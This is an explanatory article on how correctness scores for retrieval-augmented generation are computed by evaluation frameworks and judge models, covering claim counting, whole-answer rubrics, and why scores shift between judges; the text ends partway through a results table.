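# Comparing evaluation frameworks for retrieval-augmented generation, and why scores from different judge models do not transfer

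## How a retrieval-augmented answer gets a correctness score

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software retrieves passages from a document collection and a language model uses them to answer a question. Suppose a customer asks an online shop what happens if a pair of shoes doesn't fit. The system searches the shop's help pages, finds a sentence promising every customer a free full refund within 30 days, and passes it to the model with the question. The model replies that the shop gives full refunds for 30 days. This example is adapted from *Faithfulness*, a documentation page for DeepEval, a software package that scores such answers. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) describes RAG as a default design for search assistants, customer-support bots and specialist tools in fields such as finance, healthcare and law.

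Checking every answer by hand is expensive, so people who build retrieval-augmented generation systems often use a second language model, called the judge model, to decide whether each answer is correct. Software called an evaluation framework provides the judge's instructions and turns its verdicts into a score. The same answers can get a different score if the judge or the framework changes.

### From word overlap to judge models

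The traditional automatic scoring method, which predates judge models, compares an answer's words with those of a reference answer that the test's makers accept as correct. Exact match gives 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer).

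Exact match and F1 are both too low when a model gives a correct answer in a full sentence. In an example from *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), the question is where the band One Direction are from, the reference answer is "London, England", and a model replies "One Direction are from London, England". Exact match is 0. Recall is 1, but only two of the reply's six words occur in the reference, so precision is 1/3 and F1 is 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5.

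The same paper also checks the scores against human judgment. Annotators read 1,200 responses from four models and judged 961 correct. Exact match rejected 78% of those 961 and accepted one of the 239 wrong responses. GPT-4, as a judge, accepted 89% of the correct responses and 13% of the wrong ones. Recall did nearly as well, averaging 0.85 on correct responses and 0.23 on wrong ones, so counting words can be useful if extra words aren't penalized. But a response that mentions London, England only to deny it would still have a recall of 1. The reference answers in these tests were also short, averaging about 2 to 11 words.

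*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared word-overlap scores and judge-model scores with human labels on 1,288 answers to reading-comprehension questions. It used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. A value of 1 means that they rise together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation with human labels averaged 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, the two word-overlap scores. For judge models, it was 0.65 with Mistral 7B, 0.75 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.85 with Qwen 2.5 72B. Every judge matched the human labels better than word overlap did, but the correlation varied by 0.20 depending on the judge.

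### Correct, faithful and relevant

A judge can assess several properties of an answer, and their names are easy to confuse. Factual correctness is how well the answer agrees with the reference answer. Faithfulness, also called groundedness, is how well the retrieved passages support the answer, whether or not those passages are right. Answer relevance is how well the answer addresses the question. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) explicitly excludes factual accuracy from answer relevance.

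Suppose the shoe shop has since cut its refund period to 14 days, but the old help page is still in the collection. The system retrieves the old page, and the model again gives the refund period as 30 days. The answer addresses the question and the passage supports it, so it deserves full marks for relevance and faithfulness. But it is wrong, and neither score can reveal the error, though a comparison with an up-to-date reference answer would. TruLens' *The RAG Triad* says that good results on its own checks mean accurate answers only if the document collection is accurate.

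Real documents cause the same failure. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the accepted answer had changed, and gave models documents supporting the old one. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly with no document, but got 74 of those wrong when given one outdated document. The effect depends partly on the prompt. A Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers when the prompt did not tell it to trust the document and 66% when the prompt told it to follow the document. For a Qwen model, the losses were 37% and 75%. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, retrieving only outdated passages gave worse results than retrieving nothing relevant.

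An answer can also be correct without being faithful. In the One Direction example, the model named Mullingar as another place the band came from. This was true, but the passages it received did not support it.

### The frameworks

Es and colleagues built RAGAS in 2023 to work without reference answers, so its original metrics were faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance (how closely the retrieved passages stick to what the question needs). None of them measured factual correctness. TruLens covers the same three properties under the name "RAG triad", and *RagChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) credits TruLens with the idea. ARES (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) trains small judge models on synthetic examples and uses about 150 or more human labels to correct for the judges' errors. The RAGChecker framework checks each claim in an answer against both the reference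 answer and the retrieved passages. DeepEval is a Python library of judge-based metrics in which users can swap the judge and rewrite its prompts. Opik, from the company Comet, offers both rule-based scores, such as exact match, and judge-based ones (Comet, *Overview*).

RAGAS has since gained metrics that need a reference answer, including one named factual correctness, so "RAGAS score" can refer to several quantities. A high faithfulness score from RAGAS is no evidence that the retrieved passages were right.

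RAGAS also uses a judge model, so it is imprecise to contrast it with "using a judge model". According to Ragas' *Overview of Metrics*, each of its metrics of this type needs a language model and comes with prompts. Es and colleagues ran all their original prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo-16k and compared the results with a simpler method, in which ChatGPT graded each answer from 0 to 10. When human annotators picked the more faithful of two answers, RAGAS agreed with them 95% of the time and the simple grade 72% of the time. The experiment therefore compared two ways of prompting a judge. The size of the difference needs cautious interpretation because Es and colleagues broke ties at random, and a scale of 0 to 10 may well produce ties. The less faithful answers were probably also easy to spot, since ChatGPT had written them without seeing the source text.

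Correctness scores differ mainly in whether they come from counting claims or grading the whole answer. In claim counting, the judge splits texts into claims and the framework counts how many have support. The judge can instead grade the complete answer directly. Ragas offers both methods. The metric in Ragas' *Factual Correctness* counts claims, while Answer Accuracy, in Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, averages two grades of the whole answer. Muhamed (2025), in *CCRS*, prefers whole-answer grades because claim counting takes more computation and a mistake in splitting the text can cause errors in later steps.

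### The four parts of a score

Any reported score depends on the metric's definition, the rubric or prompt, the judge model and the framework's code, and a user can change each of these separately.

Frameworks can define the same metric differently. RAGAS and DeepEval both compute faithfulness as a fraction of the answer's claims, but RAGAS counts claims that the retrieved passages support, while DeepEval's formula counts claims that don't contradict them. If the shoe shop's original answer included a second claim, that exchanges take two days, and the retrieved passage didn't mention this, the answer would score 1/2 under the first definition and 2/2 under the second. DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent, though, because its question-and-answer section treats a true claim that is missing from the passages as unfaithful. A definition can also change within one framework. In 2023, RAGAS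 defined context relevance as the share of retrieved sentences that helped to answer the question. It now uses the average of two grades for the passages as a whole.

The rubric is the written instructions and scale the judge uses to assign a grade. According to Snowflake, TruLens users can configure the judging criteria, worked examples and output scale. DeepEval users can replace the default prompts entirely. The metric keeps its name after any of these changes.

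The judge model is also a setting. DeepEval defaults to GPT-5.4 and Opik to GPT-5-nano. The RAGAS documentation's sample code for factual correctness uses GPT-4o mini, while LangWatch, a platform that offers the same RAGAS metric, runs it on GPT-5 by default. Two teams that copy their settings from documentation could therefore both report RAGAS factual correctness but use different judges.

The framework's code calls the judge, reads its verdicts and calculates the score, and this arithmetic can matter more than the verdicts. Muhamed's formula for answer correctness gives exact match a weight of 0.7 and the judge's grade a weight of 0.3, so a correct paraphrase scores 0.3 even when the judge gives it full marks. In an optional DeepEval mode, a separate model, Jev, estimates the probability that each claim is truthful, and the code counts claims above 0.65 as truthful. Changing that threshold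 would change scores even if the judge stayed the same.

### Level, gap and order

When someone switches to a new judge or framework, the level, gap and order of the old scores may transfer to the new ones. The level transfers if a system that scored 80% still scores about 80%. The gap transfers if a five-point lead over another system is still a five-point lead. The order transfers if the system that was ahead is still ahead, even by a different margin. If the levels of all systems transfer, so do the gaps and the order, but the order can transfer even when the levels and gaps do not.

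Ho and colleagues had three judges mark the same answers from eight models on Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset. Quoref supplies the passages, so the test resembles the answering step of RAG, without retrieval. The figures are the percentage of answers each judge marked correct.

| Answering model | Judge: Mistral 7B | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 57.9 |
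| Mixtral 8x7B | 85.6 | 86.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 76.0 | 64.2 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.0 | 82.3 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.4 | 82.6 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 73.0 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8 | 90.6 | 89.7 |

Absolute scores did not transfer between judges. Mistral 7B v0.1 scored from 57.9 to 80.5, depending on the judge. Llama 3.1 70B beat Llama 3.1 8B with every judge, but the gap was 10.8, 17.6 or 19.0 points. For some pairs, the order also changed. Qwen 2 7B was 10.4 points ahead of Mistral 7B v0.1 with the Mistral judge and 16.3 points behind it with the Llama judge. The answers were the same each time, so the reversal comes from the judges.

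Kendall's tau measures agreement about order. It considers every pair of systems and calls a pair concordant if both judges put the same system ahead, and discordant if they disagree:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Eight models make 28 pairs. In the table, the Mistral and Llama judges agree on the order of 24 pairs and disagree on 4, so tau is (24 − 4) / 28 = 0.71. For the Mistral and Qwen judges it is 0.86. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used tau to compare ARES rankings with the correct order, and counted only values above 0.9 as a success.

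Pearson correlation can be high even when two judges' score levels differ. The Mistral and Qwen columns have a correlation of 0.96, yet the Mistral judge's scores are 8 points higher on average. Adding a constant to all of one judge's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the correlation. A high correlation is therefore no evidence that the level or the gap has transferred.

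Cohen's kappa works on individual verdicts instead of totals. It measures how often two judges put the same label on the same answer, with an allowance for agreement by chance. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Two judges who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them, and their kappa will be 0. Kappa applies to human judges too. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, two doctoral students labelled 200 responses and agreed on 76.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.621. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37%.

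## Scores made by counting claims

A claim-counting score can reflect both the correct and the incorrect points in an answer. The factual correctness metric in RAGAS, a typical example, gives each response (the RAG system's answer) a score from 0 to 1.

### The calculation in RAGAS

By default, the metric that Ragas documents works as follows:

1. The judge splits the response into claims and does the same with the reference answer.
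2. The judge checks each response claim against the reference answer and each reference claim against the response.
3. The code counts true positives (TP, response claims that the reference answer supports), false positives (FP, response claims that it does not support) and false negatives (FN, reference claims that are missing from the response).
4. The code combines the counts:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

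Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the documentation's example, the response contains one claim, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The reference answer contains the same claim and adds that the tower is 1000 feet high. So TP is 1, FP is 0 and FN is 1. Precision is 1/1 = 1.0, recall is 1/2 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1.0 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. The response loses marks only for leaving out the height.

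A setting called mode determines which of the three numbers the metric returns, so this response could score 1.0, 0.5 or 0.67. According to Ragas' *Metrics*, the default is F1. Another setting, beta, gives recall more weight than precision when it is above 1 and less when it is below 1. With the standard formula, F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), the Eiffel Tower response scores 0.56 when beta is 2 and 0.83 when beta is 0.5.

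A false positive is any claim in the response that the reference answer doesn't contain, even if the claim is true. If the response adds that the tower opened in 1889, which is true, FP becomes 1 and F1 drops to 0.5. F1 is also 0.5 if the response instead adds the false claim that the tower is 500 feet high.

### Atomicity and coverage

Two settings, both low by default, affect how many claims the judge extracts from a sentence. Atomicity sets how finely the judge splits the sentence, and coverage sets how much of the sentence's detail the claims keep.

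The documentation illustrates atomicity with a sentence that calls Albert Einstein a German theoretical physicist who developed relativity and contributed to quantum mechanics. High atomicity splits the sentence into three claims, while low atomicity keeps it whole. The coverage example describes Marie Curie as a Polish and naturalized-French physicist and chemist who did pioneering research on radioactivity. High coverage gives four claims, while low coverage gives two, that she was a physicist and that she researched radioactivity. At low coverage, the judge would never check her nationality, so an error there would not lower the response's score.

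Atomicity can change a score drastically even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the Einstein sentence is the reference answer, and the response replaces quantum mechanics with the discovery of penicillin. If the judge splits the response into three claims, two are true and precision is 2/3, but if the judge keeps it as one claim, that claim is false and precision is 0.

The effect also distorts comparisons between systems. Suppose system A gets 90% of its facts right and system B gets 80% right, with independent errors. If every fact is its own claim, their average precision is 0.90 and 0.80. If each claim bundles three facts, the averages fall to 0.9³ = 0.73 and 0.8³ = 0.51, and the gap grows from 10 points to 22.

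A judge may also miss the false part of an unsplit claim and accept the whole claim, which would give the penicillin response full marks. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a similar failure on a scientific claim about the degeneration of a type of nerve cell. The checking model reached the right verdict only when it checked the claim's three parts separately.

### Errors in splitting and in checking

The judge first splits the text into claims and then checks each one. Ragas' *Modifying prompts in metrics* explains that each stage has its own prompt and that users can replace either one. Its sample replacement for the checking prompt tells the judge to be strict and accept only what the text states directly. Ragas puts the gain in accuracy from a well-tuned prompt at 10–20% and warns that the best prompt depends on the model. So even when two judges are given identical prompts, those prompts may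 suit one better than the other.

An error in splitting the response into claims or in checking those claims changes the score. The table starts from the penicillin response, whose precision is 2/3 when the judge makes no errors.

| Judge's error | Stage | Accepted claims / all claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Rejects a true claim | Checking | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Accepts the false claim | Checking | 3/3 | 1.00 |
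| Leaves out a true claim | Splitting | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Leaves out the false claim | Splitting | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| Lists a true claim twice | Splitting | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Lists the false claim twice | Splitting | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| Invents an unsupported claim | Splitting | 2/4 | 0.50 |

Accepting the false claim and leaving it out both give 1.00, so someone would have to read the list of claims to tell which happened. A wrong verdict also matters more in a short answer. It changes precision by 0.33 here but by only 0.05 in an answer with 20 claims.

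Splitting a response into claims can be very reliable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims a language model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one misstated its source, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), a scoring method for answers to veterinary questions, had problems in 11 of 120 splits. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120.

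*MedScore* (2025) found much worse results on human medicine. One of the splitting methods it tested came from FActScore, which scores a text by the percentage of its claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. On three chatbot answers, 81.3% of the claims from this method were invalid. A different method returned no claims for 14.7% of the chatbot answers. Precision is then 0/0, so the framework's code has to substitute a number. FActScore was originally used to score biographies, which may explain why its splits worked poorly on medical advice. Evaluators should retest a splitter that works well on one kind of text before using it on another.

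### Answer correctness and RAGChecker

RAGAS also has a metric called answer correctness, which is easy to mistake for factual correctness. Ragas' *Answer correctness* defines it as a weighted average of an F1 score over statements (default weight 0.75) and semantic similarity (0.25), which measures how close the two texts are in meaning. To calculate the similarity, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers and the code compares the lists.

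In the documentation's example, the reference answer is that Einstein was born in Germany in 1879, and the response is that he was born in Spain in 1879. The year is a true positive, Spain a false positive and Germany a false negative, so F1 is 0.5. Answer correctness is then 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × similarity. The two sentences are nearly identical, so their similarity is probably high. If it were 0.9, the score would be 0.60. A response with no correct statements could still score up to 0.25 from similarity alone.

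Similarity can also lower the score of a correct response. In a second example, the response and the reference answer give the same date for the first Super Bowl, but one abbreviates "January" to "Jan", and the score is 0.95. If the statements matched fully, the similarity must have been 0.8.

Changing the judge can change this second component too. If a user calls the evaluate function without choosing an embedding model, RAGAS picks one from the same provider as the judge. By default, then, switching from an OpenAI judge to Gemini also replaces OpenAI's embeddings with Google's, and part of any change in the score may come from the embeddings rather than the judge's verdicts.

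RAGChecker's claim metrics are closer to RAGAS's factual correctness, but the two frameworks calculate recall differently. Ru and colleagues define recall as the share of the reference answer's claims that the response supports. The RAGAS formula counts true positives among the response's claims and false negatives among the reference answer's claims, and the judge may have split the two texts differently. Suppose the judge splits the reference answer into two claims, that a shop gives free full refunds and that exchanges take two days. The response covers only the refunds, but the judge splits it into three claims (there are refunds, they are full, they are free). Recall is then 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 by the RAGAS formula and 1/2 = 0.5 by RAGChecker's.

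### Leaving the checks to a smaller model

The checking stage is a standard task called natural language inference (NLI), deciding whether one text entails another. A small model trained for NLI can replace the judge at this stage, while a language model still splits the answer into claims. TruthScore works this way. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gatti Pinheiro) presents it as a faster alternative to Ragas's factual correctness metric. In a test on deliberately corrupted answers, both metrics tracked the amount of error more closely than whole-answer grades did. Ragas also lists a variant of its faithfulness metric in which a small classifier called HHEM checks the claims.

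With this design, a team can change the language model without changing the model that gives the verdicts. But the new language model may split the text differently, and the NLI model also makes errors. Frameworks can also use different formulas. TruthScore is the share of the answer's claims that the reference passage entails, which corresponds to precision in RAGAS. The Eiffel Tower response would score 1.0 on TruthScore and 0.67 on the RAGAS default.

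### How the splitting method changes scores

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurements. It calculated FActScores for biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models, using several methods of splitting text into claims but keeping the biographies and the checking model the same. Three of the methods in the table prompted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with different instructions and examples. The fourth used PredPatt, a grammatical parser, and had the same model turn its output into sentences. The scores are percentages of claims supported.

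| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Average score | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt by Wanner and colleagues | 43.5 | 33.0 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 46.9 | 43.6 |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 51.4 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| PredPatt parser | 33.2 | 24.1 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 36.5 | 31.5 |

The prompts gave similar averages, even though one produced more than twice as many claims as another. The parser's average was at least about 9 points lower, partly because it produced nonsensical claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The ranking of the systems could change even between prompts with similar averages. Alpaca 65B was 3.9 points ahead of InstructGPT with the prompt by Wanner and colleagues but 0.4 points behind with the WiCE prompt. GPT-4 was ahead of ChatGPT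 with every prompt but behind with the parser.

Changing the model that does the splitting can have a similar effect. The original FActScore results relied on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When Wanner and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct instead, the new scores for the 12 systems correlated at 0.98 with the old ones. But ChatGPT's score fell from 60.4 to 52.2 and GPT-4's from 59.9 to 55.9, which put GPT-4 ahead of ChatGPT. The splitting model may not be the only cause, because Wanner and colleagues also scored replies in which a system declined to write a biography. They recommend comparing every claim with the sentence it came from and dropping any that the sentence doesn't support. This raised ChatGPT's score from 52.2 to 59.9.

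Other experiments test whether splitting helps a checker reach the right verdict on a whole text. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compares three splitting methods with no splitting. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones. The WiCE dataset contains single claims from Wikipedia, and FELM contains longer ChatGPT responses. VeriScore is a splitting method that extracts only verifiable claims.

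| Dataset and checker | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE method | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. Each small claim is easier to check, but more claims mean more opportunities for error. The pattern has exceptions. GPT-4o-mini gained 2 points with VeriScore's splits but lost 7 with FActScore's. Much of that loss came from bad splits. When a language model reviewed and revised the FActScore splits, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 57.9 to 67.0.

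These results don't carry over directly to RAGAS, because the experiments combine the verdicts differently. In *MiniCheck* (2024), a text passes only if all its claims do. If a checker accepts 95% of true claims, with independent errors, it would pass a fully correct text of nine claims only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). RAGAS takes the share of claims accepted, so the same text would score 0.95 on average. Over-splitting is therefore likely to harm a RAGAS score less than a pass-or-fail verdict. Even with its strict rule, *MiniCheck* found that splitting left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged but cost two to four times as much.

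Newer work also finds that the best claim size varies. In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), splitting claims into atomic facts lowered accuracy by up to 7.4 points compared with asking the model directly, and forcing every claim into six fixed slots lowered it by up to 27.6 points. *MedSNIP* (2026) tested six checking models on English medical texts and favours larger snippets that keep, for example, a conclusion together with its premises. With weak checkers, though, the advantage of snippets could shrink or reverse, which fits the pattern in Hu and colleagues' results. Part of the benefit came from clearer wording rather than size. Rechecking identical text changed the F1 score by 0.013, so differences smaller than that may be noise.

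The benefit of splitting a claim into smaller ones also depends on the evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found large gains from splitting when each small claim came with its own matching evidence and reliable labels, but the gains shrank or turned into losses when the evidence matched only the original claim. This is probably less of a problem for factual correctness in RAG, where the evidence is a single reference answer that the judge can read in full.

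### Partial credit and equal weights

The main argument for claim counting is that it gives partial credit and shows where an answer went wrong. A developer who sees a precision of 2/3 for the penicillin response can open the list of claims and see that the one about penicillin is wrong. RAGChecker also looks for the source of each wrong claim. It counts the claim as noise sensitivity if a retrieved passage supports it, meaning that the system repeated misleading material, and as hallucination if no passage does. In the earlier shoe shop example, the wrong 30-day refund period came from an out-of-date help page, so it would count as noise sensitivity and the developer would know to check the documents first.

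Splitting can also lose information. Suppose a help page says that returns are free if the shoes are unworn. A judge might split this into one claim that returns are free and another about unworn shoes, losing the condition that connects them. The errors Hu and colleagues found include missing logical relationships of this kind, vague pronouns, redundant claims and changes of meaning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covers that guarantees a split preserves truth.

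Another objection is that claim counting gives trivial and central claims the same weight. Suppose the reference answer makes four claims: the shop gives full refunds, the limit is 14 days, returns are free, and refunds arrive within a week. Two responses each get one claim wrong and the other three right. The first gives the limit as 30 days, and the second gives the arrival time as two weeks. Both have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.75. But a customer who relies on the first response may miss the deadline and lose the whole refund, while a customer who relies on the second will just get the money sooner than expected.

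VetScore addresses this problem by weighting claims according to risk, so a dangerous error lowers the score more than a harmless one. But someone has to choose the weights, and two teams that choose differently will get different scores from the same verdicts.

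## Scores made by grading the whole answer

The framework sends the judge the question, the response, the reference answer and a rubric, and the judge returns a single grade for the whole answer. Unlike claim counting, which weights every claim equally, this lets the judge treat some errors as more serious than others.

### From a grade to a score

Rubrics use different scales, so frameworks often convert the grade to a number between 0 and 1:

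score = (grade − lowest grade) / (highest grade − lowest grade)

| Scale | Grades | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Three levels | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Five levels | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Percentage | 0 to 100 | 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 |

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) uses the simplest scale, in which the judge gives 1 if the response contains enough correct information to infer the answer and 0 if it doesn't. According to AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running language models, has three levels for correctness and five for completeness (how much of the necessary information the response contains). *AuthTrace* (2026) has four levels, from 0 to 3, and divides the grade by 3.

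Dividing a grade by the top grade converts it correctly to a scale of 0 to 1 only if the lowest grade is 0. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 4 becomes 0.8 instead of 0.75, and a completely wrong answer gets 0.2 instead of 0.

Partial credit also makes averages harder to interpret. On a three-level scale where partly correct answers score 0.5, a system averages 0.7 if 70% of its answers are correct and the rest wrong, but also if 40% are correct and the rest partly correct. On a correct-or-incorrect scale, the first system would still score 0.7, but the second could score anything from 0.4 to 1, depending on how many partly correct answers the judge accepts.

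### Answer Accuracy in RAGAS

RAGAS calls its whole-answer metric Answer Accuracy. Ragas describes the calculation as follows:

1. The judge compares the response with the reference answer and gives 0 (inaccurate, or an answer to a different question), 2 (partial agreement) or 4 (exact agreement).
2. A second prompt swaps the roles of the response and the reference answer, and the judge grades them again.
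3. The code divides each grade by 4 and averages the two results.

The score can therefore be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) explains that the swap is meant to reduce position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt.

The swap can also affect scores for incomplete answers. In the Eiffel Tower example, where claim counting gave 0.67, the response leaves out the tower's height, so the judge would probably give it 2 for partial agreement. After the swap, the judge grades the fuller text against the shorter one. A judge that mainly checks for missing information might then give 4, for a score of (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. A judge that requires an exact match would give 2 again, for a score of 0.5.

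If one of the two grades is invalid, the code uses the other alone. A response with grades of 2 and 4 would normally score 0.75, but it would score 0.5 if the 4 were invalid and 1 if the 2 were invalid. If a judge often breaks the required format, many of its scores will come from one prompt instead of two.

Answer Accuracy needs two calls to the judge, while the answer correctness metric needs three and uses many more tokens. But Answer Accuracy returns no explanation of its score.

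### The same answer under different rubrics

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return shoes. The reference answer gives the limit as 14 days and adds that refunds are full, returns are free and the money arrives within a week. The response is just "14 days".

This response scores 1 under the rubric that requires enough correct information to infer the answer. The rating template in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) gives 0.5 to a response that contains some but not all of the reference answer's information. On Bedrock's completeness scale, the response gets 1 out of 4, or 0.25, if the judge considers all four facts necessary, because it then has less than half of the necessary information. These scores differ even if all three judges agree that the response contains one correct fact and leaves out three.

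Two rubrics in the same paper can also give the same response different scores. *Benchmarking Multimodal RAG through a Chart-based Document Question-Answering Generation Framework* (2025) measures coverage and correctness. If a question asks for two values and the response gives only one, coverage is 0.5 but correctness is 0. In *ScalableRAG* (2026), partial credit depends on the type of question. A response that names three of the four items on a list scores 0.75, but a count that is off by one scores 0.

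Rubrics differ even more on how to score "I don't know". *ScalableRAG* marks a response of "insufficient evidence" incorrect whenever a reference answer exists. Under Bedrock's completeness prompt for RAG, a statement that there isn't enough information counts as complete and scores 1, whether or not it is true. The prompt in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, which is for general evaluation rather than RAG, accepts such a statement only if the information is missing.

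*CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for RAG systems, gives 1 for a perfect response, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 for a missing one such as "I don't know", and −1 for an incorrect one. Rescaling these scores to run from 0 to 1 gives "I don't know" a 0.5.

These rules can change which system is ahead. Suppose system A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and says "I don't know" to 20. System B gets 75 right and 25 wrong. If the score is the share of correct answers, B leads by 0.75 to 0.70. With the *CRAG* rule, A leads by 0.60 to 0.50. The judge has made no mistakes in either case. A company may prefer A if it loses customers over wrong answers, or B if its users can easily check the answers.

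A judge can also leave some questions ungraded. In *GroUSE* (2024), the judge gives no completeness grade if the retrieved passages contain nothing that precisely answers the question. Suppose this happens for 20 of 100 questions and the other 80 responses average 0.9. The overall average is 0.9 if the code skips the ungraded responses and 0.72 if it counts them as 0.

Extra correct detail can also lower a score. Suppose the response gives the 14-day limit and adds, correctly, that the shop sells gift cards. The judge in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) has instructions to accept additional correct context, so the response scores 1. *RAGXplain* (2025) also allows extra information unless it stops users from solving their problem. But the *AuthTrace* judge checks for facts that the question didn't ask for. If it lowers the grade from 3 to 2, the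 score falls to 0.67.

Now suppose the response gives the correct limit but adds that returns cost 5 euros, when they are free. The customer can still infer the answer to the question, so the first rubric gives 1. Bedrock's correctness scale gives 0.5 to responses that are partly correct and partly incorrect. Han and colleagues told their human annotators to give 0 for factual conflicts. In *CRAG*, a perfect response can't contain any hallucinated content, so this one would get 0.5 if the error is minor and −1 if the false fee makes the response incorrect.

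### The range of numbers

A judge's scores can change when only the range of numbers it can give changes. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 ranges. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote responses to benchmark questions and then graded them for correctness, completeness and quality. The prompt asked for one number between a minimum and a maximum but didn't explain what the numbers meant. The responses and the rest of the prompt stayed the same for every range, and the code converted all grades to a scale of 0 to 100.

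The table shows some of the average scores. MATH-500 and AIME contain math problems, Arena-Hard contains difficult user requests, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Range | MATH-500 | AIME | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 70.7 | 97.4 | 83.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 85.7 | 67.4 | 94.9 | 80.2 |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 69.7 | 93.3 | 81.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 93.3 | 82.5 |
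| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 67.8 | 88.3 | 77.2 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 65.7 | 89.9 | 77.6 |

Familiar score ranges gave different results, as did the unusual range of 0.74 to 1.48. Arena-Hard scores fell by 4.1 points when the range changed from 0–5 to 0–100. Differences of about one point may be noise.

Individual scores changed more than the averages did. Across the 12 other ranges, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 score for the same response by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. On tasks with checkable answers, 11.8% of scores differed by more than 10 points, compared with 19.9% on tasks that needed more judgment. None of the benchmarks tested RAG. Grading factual correctness against a reference answer is probably closer to the tasks with checkable answers, though grading a long answer with several partly correct points may be closer to those that needed more judgment.

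GPT-5-mini's tendency to give certain numbers explains the largest changes. On the 0–5 range, it gave the top grade 78.9% of the time. On a range of 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 58.5% of the time. The formula converts 7.0 to (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.8, so responses that would probably have received full marks on the 0–5 range lost 20 points.

Kim and colleagues then compared 17 judges on science and mathematics questions. For eight of them, the table gives the average absolute difference between a response's scores on the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges. It also gives AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

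| Judge | Average difference (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 0.934 |
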